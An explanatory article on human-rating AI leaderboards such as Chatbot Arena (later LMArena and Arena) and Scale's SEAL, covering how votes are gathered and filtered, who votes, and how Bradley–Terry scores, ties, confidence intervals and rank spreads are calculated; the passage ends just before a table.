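# Human-rating leaderboards for AI models: what Chatbot Arena, SEAL and similar platforms measure and miss

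## What human-rating leaderboards are and how they began

A human-rating leaderboard ranks AI models by how much people like their answers. The best known is a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Most of the models on it are large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that write a reply to whatever a person types (the prompt). Within a year of the opening, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's makers on how it works, described it as one of the most cited rankings in the field.

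A visitor to the site types a prompt, such as a request for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two answers appear side by side, from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the names after the vote, which completes one "battle". It then draws a new pair of hidden models for the next battle, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

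Arena hides the models' names so that a company's reputation cannot influence the vote. According to its *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the site's other comparison mode, where visitors pick the two models themselves. Chiang and colleagues deliberately left the prompt box empty, hoping for as wide a range of requests as possible. Arena's home page now also suggests a few tasks, such as building a dashboard or a browser game.

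### What was wrong with fixed tests

In early 2023 researchers mostly compared language models on static benchmarks. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with known answers, and a program scores each model's responses. On a multiple-choice question about anatomy, for example, the program checks whether the model chose the correct option. MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are typical. Such tests cost little to run and anyone can repeat them, which is partly why they became the standard method.

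Benchmark questions end up in training data because they are posted on the public web, where developers gather training text. A model that saw a question and its answer in training can get it right without being able to solve similar ones. Researchers call this contamination. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models once those models answer nearly everything correctly, which is known as saturation. An answer key can't be used to grade the boiler letter, because many different letters could be good, and it is very hard to write a program that grades them. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the research collective LMSYS announced the site, gave this last difficulty as the reason for using human judges.

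These complaints don't all point to the same cure. New questions deal with contamination, and harder new questions deal with saturation, and neither needs a single voter. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, publishes new problems all the time and a program can check the solutions. Only the open-ended answer really calls for a judge. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks along these two lines, by where the questions come from and by what settles the score:

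| | A correct answer settles the score | Preference settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh questions | Codeforces contests | Chatbot Arena |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are sets of open-ended prompts for which GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, judges the answers instead of a human. LMSYS had used GPT-4 as a judge to test its own chat model, Vicuna, and found that the approach did not scale well to a long and growing list of models.

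LMArena has no answer key for a model to memorise, but developers can still prepare a model for it. In June 2025 LMArena said that around 70% of prompts each month were new, and concluded that no model could predict what it would face. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because roughly 30% of prompts are not new. A developer can also train a model towards the sort of answer voters like without seeing any prompt in advance.

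### Choices, grades and the records they leave

People can judge answers in two main ways. In a pairwise judgement, they see two answers side by side and choose the better one ("the second letter is better than the first"). In a Likert rating, they use a fixed ordered scale to grade either a single answer ("this letter is a 4 out of 5") or the strength of a preference ("the second letter is slightly better").

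Chiang and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers because it is difficult to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. Visitors can say which of two answers they prefer even if one would score an answer 4 and another would score it 3. But a preference doesn't show how good either answer was, so a comparison of two excellent answers can end in the same vote as a comparison of two poor ones. The "both are bad" button recovers only a little of the lost information.

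Either kind of judgement produces preference data, which are records of the answers people preferred. A record might hold the boiler prompt, the two letters and the fact that the second one won. Developers use these records to rank models and also to train them, and the practice is older than Arena. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already released 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of about 2,400 each. The Arena set that Chiang and colleagues describe held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. So the main changes with Arena were who did the judging and that the judges brought their own questions.

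LMSYS also wanted a ranking that could handle many models even when some pairs had not met often enough, place a new model after relatively few battles, and put all the models in one order. Existing systems rarely did all of this, so LMSYS borrowed the Elo system from chess, which turns wins and losses into a rating for each player. Arena has since changed to a related statistical method. LMSYS built the single order into the design before anyone had voted, although human preferences don't necessarily form one.

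### From research project to company

The site opened on 24 April 2023, and a week later LMSYS published the first table, which ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes. Vicuna came first with 1169 points and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. On the chess rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 311 means Vicuna should beat the last model about 86 times in 100. Vicuna was LMSYS's own model, which created a possible conflict of interest, although voters could not see the models' names. The result was also modest because the table did not include the strongest commercial models. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude joined the battles just afterwards.

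By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and it was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 new votes a day. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 the site had more than 3 million votes and 400 public models, according to Arena's (2026) list of announcements, and the project became a company that month. Its founders, who had begun as researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in June 2025 that they had not set out to build a company.

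Most of the growth came after that. By LMArena's count, visitors cast 50 million votes between May 2025 and early January 2026, across text, images, video, search and web design. The site now covered much more than language models, so on 28 January 2026 the company announced that it was dropping "LM" from its name to become Arena. It had more than 5 million monthly users at the time. The latest full count is from the end of June 2026. *$100M in eight months*, a post by chief executive Angelopoulos marking a revenue milestone, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. By October the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to a report on its new funding by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

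There is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also lets people chat with a single model, without offering a vote. The text ranking, which is what most people mean when they talk about Arena, uses only a fraction of the 82 million. On 18 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9,191,536 votes about 422 models, which is still a very large number of human judgements by the standards of the field.

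The site's rapid growth also affects how far early research applies. The first two years supplied under 4% of the votes the site had by mid-2026. When Chiang and colleagues examined the voters and the quality of their votes, there were 90,000 voters, probably including a large share who followed AI closely. The findings may well hold for the millions who came later, but the early data can't show whether they do.

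On 29 May 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, launched the SEAL leaderboards, a rival to Arena that relies on experts rather than public voters. Experts write the prompts, which Scale keeps secret, and judges must pass interviews and tests in their subject. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) listed the unchecked expertise of voters among the problems with community rankings, and introduced the first tables, which covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and work in several languages. In September 2025 Scale added Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of people who use Scale's chat tool.

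### A vote, an average and a rank

Arena prints the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" above its text leaderboard. Getting from one person's opinion of a response to an answer takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong even if the others are sound. It helps to consider separately what one judgement measures, what an average of many judgements measures, and what a user with a particular task can learn from a rank.

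A single vote shows that one person, on one occasion, preferred one answer to another, but not why. A letter about a tenant's rights may win because it gets those rights correct, because it is warmer, or because it has tidy headings. LMArena's own researchers try to split preference into parts such as tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. If a visitor asks whether two medicines are safe together and doesn't know the answer, the vote may mostly reflect how convincing each reply looked. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is good evidence that visitors are not clicking at random. It is weaker evidence that they reward correctness, because formatting can influence experts too.

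Averaging removes some of this. Slips and passing moods cancel out over thousands of votes, but a taste that most voters share does not, and more votes only measure it more precisely. The average also depends on who voted and what they asked. In January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. An average can also hide large differences between subjects. If code and poetry are equally common, a model that wins every battle about code and loses every battle about poetry can end up with the same score as a model that wins half of each.

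People choosing a model usually see only its rank. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16–22 November 2026 with 1527 points (±10) and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 (±5). Given those margins, the order of the two could easily be reversed. The models in places seven to ten are within 2 points of each other. Leaving ties aside, a 2-point lead corresponds to slightly more than 50 wins in 100, and the leader's 45-point lead over the thirtieth model to about 56 in 100. Among the nine models ranked in 2023, the figure for first against last was 86 in 100. Someone whose tastes and tasks are typical of Arena's voters would still prefer the thirtieth model's answer to the leader's more than four times in ten.

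Few people's tasks are typical. In the same week's ranking for front-end web development, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth, 55 points behind. In the text ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, with a different setting for how long it works on an answer. The web development ranking is more useful to somebody who wants a website built, but they would probably want to check the price column too, since Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Gemini 4 Carbon for the same amount of text. The score doesn't include price, but Arena has begun to account for it in a separate label at the top of the page. In November, the "Daily Driver" was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model outside the top ten that Arena describes as near the frontier at a tenth of the price.

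## How a vote is collected and who casts it

Every vote in Arena's text ranking starts with a visitor's own request. Before typing it, visitors accept terms that allow the site to publish their conversations. They also judge the answers themselves, which helps because they know what they wanted. For example, a tenant asking for a letter to the landlord, after already complaining twice about a broken boiler, can tell that a draft is too polite when a hired judge might miss it.

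Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, but different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes in its description of one of Arena's public datasets. One model may therefore get easier prompts than another, and it takes many battles for these differences to average out. Two visitors also hardly ever judge the same two answers, so the votes alone can't show how often people would agree.

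The platform draws the two models and includes new and leading ones more often. If visitors chose the pairs, fans could keep matching a favourite with weak opponents.

Follow-up messages before the vote go to the same two models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The tenant might ask both models to make the letter firmer and vote after seeing the second drafts. Since a redesign in May 2025, visitors can also continue the conversation after voting, with two new models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen.

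Around 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, an average of about 1.4 votes per conversation. In the other 30%, the models were continuing a conversation that other models began, so these votes measure something slightly different. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later battles, though the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later battles than in first ones. A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it continues other models' conversations, which matters little to someone who uses only one model.

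Chatbot Arena added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after the site opened. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted the choices in almost 1.8 million battles between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, without users requesting them. Arena (2026) tells users that they will return to their ordinary chat after voting. These votes have counted in the rankings since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Users can skip the choice, and Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote favors one model over the other.

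The change brings in people who came to get something done, which probably makes the voters more like ordinary users. But their votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. The preference for the left answer may come from people pressing the first button so they can get back to their work. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

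### What Arena removes before counting

A visitor can uncover a model's hidden name by asking who made it. Chiang and colleagues searched for names such as "GPT", "Claude" and "OpenAI" and dropped the conversations that contained them. A keyword search also removes harmless conversations, such as a student's question about the history of OpenAI. In July 2025 Arena strengthened the filter with a language model that looks for prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, such as "What is your name?". It flags fewer than 4% of votes. Neither method catches votes from regular users who recognise a model by its usual phrases or layout.

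A second filter caps the number of battles Arena keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes. Without the filter, a few stock prompts, such as "hi" or a well-known riddle, could strongly influence the ranking. The filter compares digital fingerprints of the text, so a reworded riddle probably still counts as new.

Smaller filters remove image requests that people typed into the text section by mistake, battles that paired a model with itself, and votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 Arena rebuilt the whole process to apply its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed.

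### Why visitors choose instead of grading

Arena's designers chose comparison because they could not hold a crowd to one grading standard. If visitors graded answers individually, a generous visitor might give a poor answer a 4 while a strict one gave a good answer a 3, and the poor answer would rank higher. A company with a small team of raters can learn each person's habits from thousands of grades and correct for them, but Arena can't do that with visitors who cast only a handful of votes each. When one person compares two answers, their strictness applies to both and largely cancels out.

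Arena's votes later provided good evidence for that decision. The "both are bad" button is the closest thing to a grade in a battle, because the visitor has to decide whether either answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

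Visitors' choices between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, those who picked a winner picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

Voters seem to have become harder to please. The same voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. People may also have asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues couldn't check this directly because the log they used has no prompt text, but the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with no follow-up. If Arena had collected grades, an unchanged model would probably have seemed to get worse.

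### What people ask

The 2024 paper covers conversations up to January of that year. Prompts averaged 95 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 70 words of English, and conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort the prompts by meaning into 600 groups. The largest group held about 1% of the prompts, and most held less than 0.5%.

"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" treats the small size of its prompt groups as a sign of variety. The prompts do range widely, from poetry to medical questions, but one activity could still dominate if it is split across many groups. Python basics, Python games, database queries and C++ multi-threading were separate groups, each with 0.2% or 0.3% of prompts. Together, programming groups like these could make up a large share.

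A newer dataset holds 135,634 votes on 53 models from 17 April to 24 July 2025. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described it as the latest public release in September 2026. *mR3* (2025), which used it to train automated judges, reports the languages in the dataset. LMArena's analysis reports the kinds of prompt, but counts only the first vote in each conversation and only conversations on the redesigned site.

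| | Up to January 2024 | April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 52% |
| Next languages | Chinese 5%, all others under 2% | Polish 10%, Russian 7%, Chinese 5% |
| Follow-up turns | 1.3 turns on average | 18% had more than one turn |
| Prompt length | 95 tokens on average | 13% classed as long |
| Subjects | 600 groups, the largest about 1% | Coding 26%, creative writing 12%, mathematics 7% |

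The largest change is in language. Polish had twice the share of votes that Chinese had, although its speakers, around 40 million, are a tiny fraction of the number who speak Chinese. The mix evidently depends on where the site is popular, so it is a poor guide to how many people use AI in each language. Other languages can be scarce even in very large collections. French made up 1.5% of an earlier set of a million LMSYS chats, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which presents a comparison site that the French government built partly to fill this gap.

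There is no clear sign that battles got longer. If the 18% of conversations with follow-ups averaged 2.7 turns, the overall average would still be 1.3. Since the redesign, people can continue a conversation after voting, and the later turns belong to new battles.

LMArena also reported that coding and "hard" prompts had become more common. Hard prompts reached 37% of the total, but the real increase may be smaller because the company had changed the language model that assigns the labels. Its test results imply that the new model classifies about a fifth more prompts as hard than the old one did on the same set. The reported share of coding prompts is probably a little high too, because in October 2025 the company removed prompts that only looked like code from that category. A stricter label for expert-level prompts, introduced that November, applied to 5.5% of prompts.

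These shares matter because a model's advantage can depend heavily on the request. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 29 of 30 on Python games but only 16 of 30 on film recommendations. A larger share of programming questions would therefore have increased GPT-4's lead even if neither model had changed.

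The mix of prompts has changed again since the 2025 release. Arena says the battles it inserts into ordinary chats bring longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. The 2025 release is only about 1.5% as large as the set of votes behind the November 2026 text ranking, so outsiders have few ways to check what people ask now.

Some kinds of work, such as work with confidential documents, are probably rare in all of these datasets. Arena advises visitors to leave sensitive information out of their conversations, which would exclude a doctor's patient notes or a lawyer's client contracts. Chiang and colleagues also warned that chats on a public website might not reflect specialised use or the use of models inside a company's products.

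### Who votes

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, but they had not surveyed anyone. Arena now describes a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. Its published data don't include voters' ages, countries or jobs. Scale AI knows the professions of voters on Showdown, and *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that profession affects which models people prefer.

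The public log shows that some people vote far more than others. It contains 491,867 voter identifiers, which LMSYS derived from network addresses, with fewer than four votes each on average. Yet the most active 1% accounted for 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. About 6% of identifiers appeared over a month or more, and these accounted for 29% of the votes. The figures are approximate because a university can share one address and a phone can use several. Still, they suggest that a small group votes regularly while many more people vote a few times and leave.

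*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that people decide whether to use Arena and then whether to vote, so voters are self-selected twice. LMArena argues that unpaid votes are of high quality because they come from genuine interest. It is right that unpaid voters don't rush through battles to earn a fee, which can be a problem with paid raters. But visitors also get free use of expensive models, which Chiang and colleagues counted on to attract them. Someone who only wanted a letter written can copy the first good draft and leave without reading the other.

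LMArena also tells visitors not to feel pressure to vote when they are unsure. This should reduce random votes, but it may also keep many close battles out of the ranking, which would make the gaps between models look larger than they are.

### What a vote leaves out

After a battle over the boiler letter, Arena can store the prompt, both letters, their length and formatting, and the visitor's choice. The basic ranking calculation needs much less. The sample code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking software, loads only the first model, the second model and the result of each battle.

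A vote also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Someone who found one letter far better presses the same button as someone who could hardly tell the two apart. NVIDIA offers a comparison tool that does record strength, with five choices from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", plus options to reject both answers or skip. But more choices take more effort, and people may disagree about what "strongly" means, which is part of the trouble with grades.

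The public log records when each vote was cast but not how long the visitor spent reading. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles and check the facts, each battle took three to five minutes. A visitor's vote counts the same regardless of how long it took.

People also usually vote before they have used the answer. The tenant may never send the winning letter, or may send it and get no reply, but the vote doesn't change. A careful visitor comparing code can run both programs before voting, but their vote looks the same as one from someone who only glanced at the code.

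Arena has started to collect some of this in its Agent Mode, where a single model carries out a longer task, such as building a website, and there is no second answer to compare. Arena (2026) ranks models there by how often users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, how well the model responds to corrections, and how reliably it runs commands. But a user can confirm that a website is finished before finding out that its contact form doesn't work.

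## How votes become scores and ranks

Arena's ranking is calculated from a long list of battles, each recording which two models met and which one won. The calculation has to account for the strength of each model's opponents, because ranking by win rate alone would put models that face harder opponents at a disadvantage. A new model that often meets the leaders might win 45% of its battles and still be better than an old model that won 55% against weak opponents.

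Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model one score and derives every win rate from the difference between two scores. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. On Arena's scale the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's score minus B's score

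If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70.4 points. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by about 141 points. A's odds against C are then 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

Arena depends on this kind of inference. It reported that its text ranking covered 427 models on 22 November 2026, which makes about 91,000 possible pairs. Voters can't have compared many of those pairs directly, because the older model had left the site before the newer one existed.

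| Lead in points | Expected wins in 100 battles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

For leads of up to about 100 points, dividing by seven gives a good estimate of how far the win rate is above 50%.

Only the differences between scores in a ranking are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose a reference point. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe scaling up the raw scores and adding 1000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step they call purely cosmetic. Scores from different rankings are therefore not comparable. In late November 2026, the leader in front-end web development had 1822 points and the leader in text had 1527, but this doesn't mean that any model is better at web development than at conversation.

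### How the fit finds the scores

Voters don't score the models, so the software looks for the set of scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

In the earlier example, A received 60 votes and B received 40. If A's chance of winning each battle is p, the probability of those votes is proportional to p^60 × (1 − p)^40. Equal scores give a p of 0.5. A 70-point lead gives a p of 0.6 and makes the votes about 7.5 times as probable as equal scores do. A 141-point lead gives a p of 0.69, and the probability falls to about a seventh of its peak. The fitted lead is 70 points because that is where the probability peaks.

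With hundreds of models, the software adjusts all the scores together to find the set with the lowest total penalty across all votes. A vote's penalty is small if the scores made that result likely and large if they made it unlikely. For example, if the scores give model A a 69% chance of winning, a vote for A adds 0.37 to the total and a vote against A adds 1.18.

Votes rarely fit together as neatly as in the first example. Suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 60 of 100 battles instead of the predicted 69. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A about 47 points above B and B about 47 points above C, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. Each prediction is off by about 3 percentage points, but each model's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. For example, A won 120 of its 200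 battles, and the scores predict 57 wins against B and 63 against C. The fit produces scores even if one score per model is a poor description of people's preferences.

This calculation is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. Arena says it uses this method partly for its flexibility, since the same regression can include the length and formatting of the answers.

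LMArena has released its ranking software, Arena-Rank, under a free licence, so anyone can check the method. A few lines of code load the 2025 dataset and print a ranking. The sample output puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1124 points and an interval from 1118 to 1131. Arena also says that the code and released data let anyone audit the leaderboard, but this overstates what outsiders can check, because few of the votes are public.

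### Why Arena stopped using Elo

For its first seven months Arena used Elo, the chess system, which is based on the same win-rate formula but updates the scores after every game:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a chosen constant. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and K is 32. If A wins the first battle and B wins the second, A finishes on 998.5 and B on 1001.5. If B wins first and A second, the final scores are swapped, so the most recent winner comes out ahead even though the votes are the same.

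Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A larger value of Elo's K setting increases that weight, which suits a fast-improving beginner, while a smaller value suits an experienced player. The choice of K can also change the ranking. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) raises this problem with Elo's settings.

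Chiang and colleagues had tried to reduce the effect of battle order by shuffling all the battles 1,000 times and averaging the scores. This made the ranking stable, but the margins of error were too wide because they included the variation that Elo itself creates. In December 2023 they switched to fitting all the votes at once, since they had the whole history of battles and most of the models never changed. The scores and ranking stayed almost the same, so the main benefit was narrower margins of error.

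The switch also meant treating each version of a model as a separate competitor. Arena had previously combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4. Once separated, the March 2023 version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning about 57 times in 100. Chiang and colleagues cautioned that the March version had left the site before many newer models arrived, and that the visitors and their prompts might have changed since. They brought it back to collect direct comparisons, and it still appeared strong in its first 1,000 new votes.

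Elo's one advantage is that it favours recent votes, so its scores would adjust if a company changed a hosted model without telling anyone, while the Bradley–Terry fit would average the old behaviour with the new. Arena tries to prevent such changes by requesting a specific version of each model when it can. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an Elo-type score's failure to settle as both its benefit and its drawback.

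### When some pairs meet more often

When preferences don't follow the formula exactly, the scores can depend heavily on which models meet most often. In the example where A wins 60% against both B and C, and B wins 60% against C, an ordinary fit would put A about 70 points ahead of C if nearly all the battles were between those two. With the same win rates, it would put A about 141 points ahead if they almost never met. If preferences did follow the formula, more battles between A and C would just make the estimate of their gap more precise.

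Chiang and colleagues deal with this by giving each vote a weight of one divided by the chance of drawing that pair. If Arena draws A and C ten times as often as A and B, each vote on A and B counts ten times as much. Every pair then has equal influence, and the fit puts A 94 points ahead of C however often Arena pairs them.

Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased even when some models are more likely to be drawn than others. This is a reasonable claim about how models are paired, but the weights don't correct for who votes or what they ask. The weights also add some noise, because a few votes on a rare pair can have a large effect.

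### How to count a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't handle ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. Suppose model A wins 45 battles against model B, loses 25 and ties 30. A gets 45 plus 15, or 60 wins out of 100, which gives it a lead of 70 points. If Arena ignored the ties, A would have 45 wins out of 70, or 64%, and a lead of 102 points.

A win rate calculated from Arena's ordinary table counts half of the ties as wins, so the leader's share of decisive votes is usually a little higher. Arena also publishes a version of the table without ties. For 9–15 November 2026, the leader scored 1526 ±10 from 4,273 votes in the ordinary table and 1550 ±13 from 3,309 votes in the version without ties. Removing ties increased its lead over the model in eighth place from 25 points to 31, which raised its expected win rate against that model from 53.6% to 54.4%.

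Other formulas give ties a probability of their own. Davidson's 1970 formula converts each score into a strength, 10^(score/400). If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where ν is fitted to match how often people vote for a tie. If equally good models tie a quarter of the time, ν is two thirds, and models 400 points apart tie 16% of the time. The score difference then directly gives the odds of winning among votes that aren't ties, since the tie term doesn't affect the ratio of a to b. An older formula by Rao and Kupper assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold.

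Neither formula fits Arena's votes well when it uses the same tie setting for every pair of models. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Because some models evidently tie more often than their scores would predict, the researchers gave each model its own tendency to tie, which cut the errors roughly a hundredfold. The better fit is not in itself evidence that counting ties as half wins puts the models in the wrong order.

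### How certain a score is

The number after "±" in Arena's table gives a confidence interval, the range in which the score plausibly lies given the limited number of votes. Arena-Rank's sample program uses 95% intervals, which means that if people repeated the voting many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce.

Scores based on few votes are imprecise. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the 95% interval for A's lead is roughly 70 ±70 points, so the two models could be almost equal. Making the interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many votes, so 6,000 wins in 10,000 votes would give a lead of about 70 ±7 points.

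The bootstrap is one way to estimate a score's confidence interval. The software randomly draws votes from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then fits the scores again. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain each score is. Chiang and colleagues compared this with the "sandwich" formula, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model isn't exactly right. They chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals when there were many votes. In simulations, its intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. Arena-Rank also calculates its intervals by formula, one of several changes that made it more than 30 times faster than the old code.

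Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually waits for more. That minimum is quite low. In the November table, a model with 819 votes had an interval of ±21 points. An interval of ±20 around a score of 1500 would span 1480 to 1520, which in that table included every score from third place to thirty-first.

These intervals only account for chance in the votes, not for tastes or mistakes that most voters share.

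### Choosing which models meet

Because votes are limited, Chiang and colleagues designed a rule for Arena that picks a pair of models more often when one more vote would do more to reduce uncertainty about the pair's win rate. If two pairs are equally hard to predict, one with 10 votes so far would come up over 900 times as often as one with 1,000. Evenly matched pairs also get more battles, because their results are harder to predict.

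They tested the rule by fitting scores to 213,576 real votes, then using those scores to simulate new ones:

| What they wanted to estimate | Votes with random pairs | Votes with chosen pairs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of win rates for every pair | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Scores | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The public ranking depends on the scores, so the relevant saving is the smaller one, 800 votes, which was less than a day's supply at the time. The difference makes sense because the rule is designed to estimate the win rate of each pair, while a score combines a model's results against all its opponents, so a vote on almost any pair helps to place the models. The target for the scores was also fairly loose, at about 52 points on Arena's scale, and the simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, which real voters don't.

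Arena's published policies describe a simpler way to choose models for battles. Under an earlier version, LMArena gave a new model a weight of 5 in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, then a weight of 1, while each of the top ten had a weight of 3. Under the April 2026 policy, public models usually have equal chances of being drawn, except that new and leading models get extra battles. These get new models onto the leaderboard sooner and give visitors a better chance of seeing strong answers, which probably matters more to the site than needing 5% fewer votes.

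### From intervals to ranks

If two models' scores are close and their intervals are wide, the votes don't show which model is better. Arena used to handle this by letting models share ranks. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals were entirely above its own, so several models could share first place.

On 14 November 2025 Arena changed the rule. Every model now has its own "raw rank", which is its place in order of score. Beside it, Arena prints a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread uses the old calculation. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's interval. The examples below combine scores and spreads from Arena's table for 9–15 November 2026 with model names from IT之家's weekly digest. The last column applies the old rule to the same intervals.

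| Raw rank | Model | Score | Rank spread | Old shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ±10 | 1–3 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ±5 | 1–3 | 1 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ±6 | 1–8 | 1 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 3–10 | 3 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1485 ±10 | 9–50 | 9 |

The old rule favored models with few votes, because their wide intervals made it hard for other models to be clearly ahead of them. Under that rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ranked ninth, although its score put it twenty-fourth. The new table gives a more accurate picture, provided that people read the spread. A company whose model comes first can still advertise the raw rank alone, while under the old rule its model would have shared first place with two others.

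Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be misleading. The spreads of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, but their score intervals don't overlap, since the bottom of Carbon's is 1516 and the top of Opus's is 1513. Scores and their intervals are a better way to compare two particular models.

Overlapping intervals don't always mean a tie. Gemini 4 Argon was 11 points ahead of Muse Wonder, and their intervals just touched. But it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 5² + 6², or about 8 points, rather than the 11 from adding the two margins. Argon's lead was larger than 8 points, so by that test it was ahead.

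Making so many comparisons creates the opposite problem. On average, about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals would miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that a formal guarantee for a whole ranking needs wider intervals that are all correct at once. The strict overlap rule partly compensates for this, but the spread is still best treated as a rough guide.

### Reading a current table

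These rows come from the text ranking for 23–29 November 2026, as reported by IT之家. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores, counting each tie as half a win.

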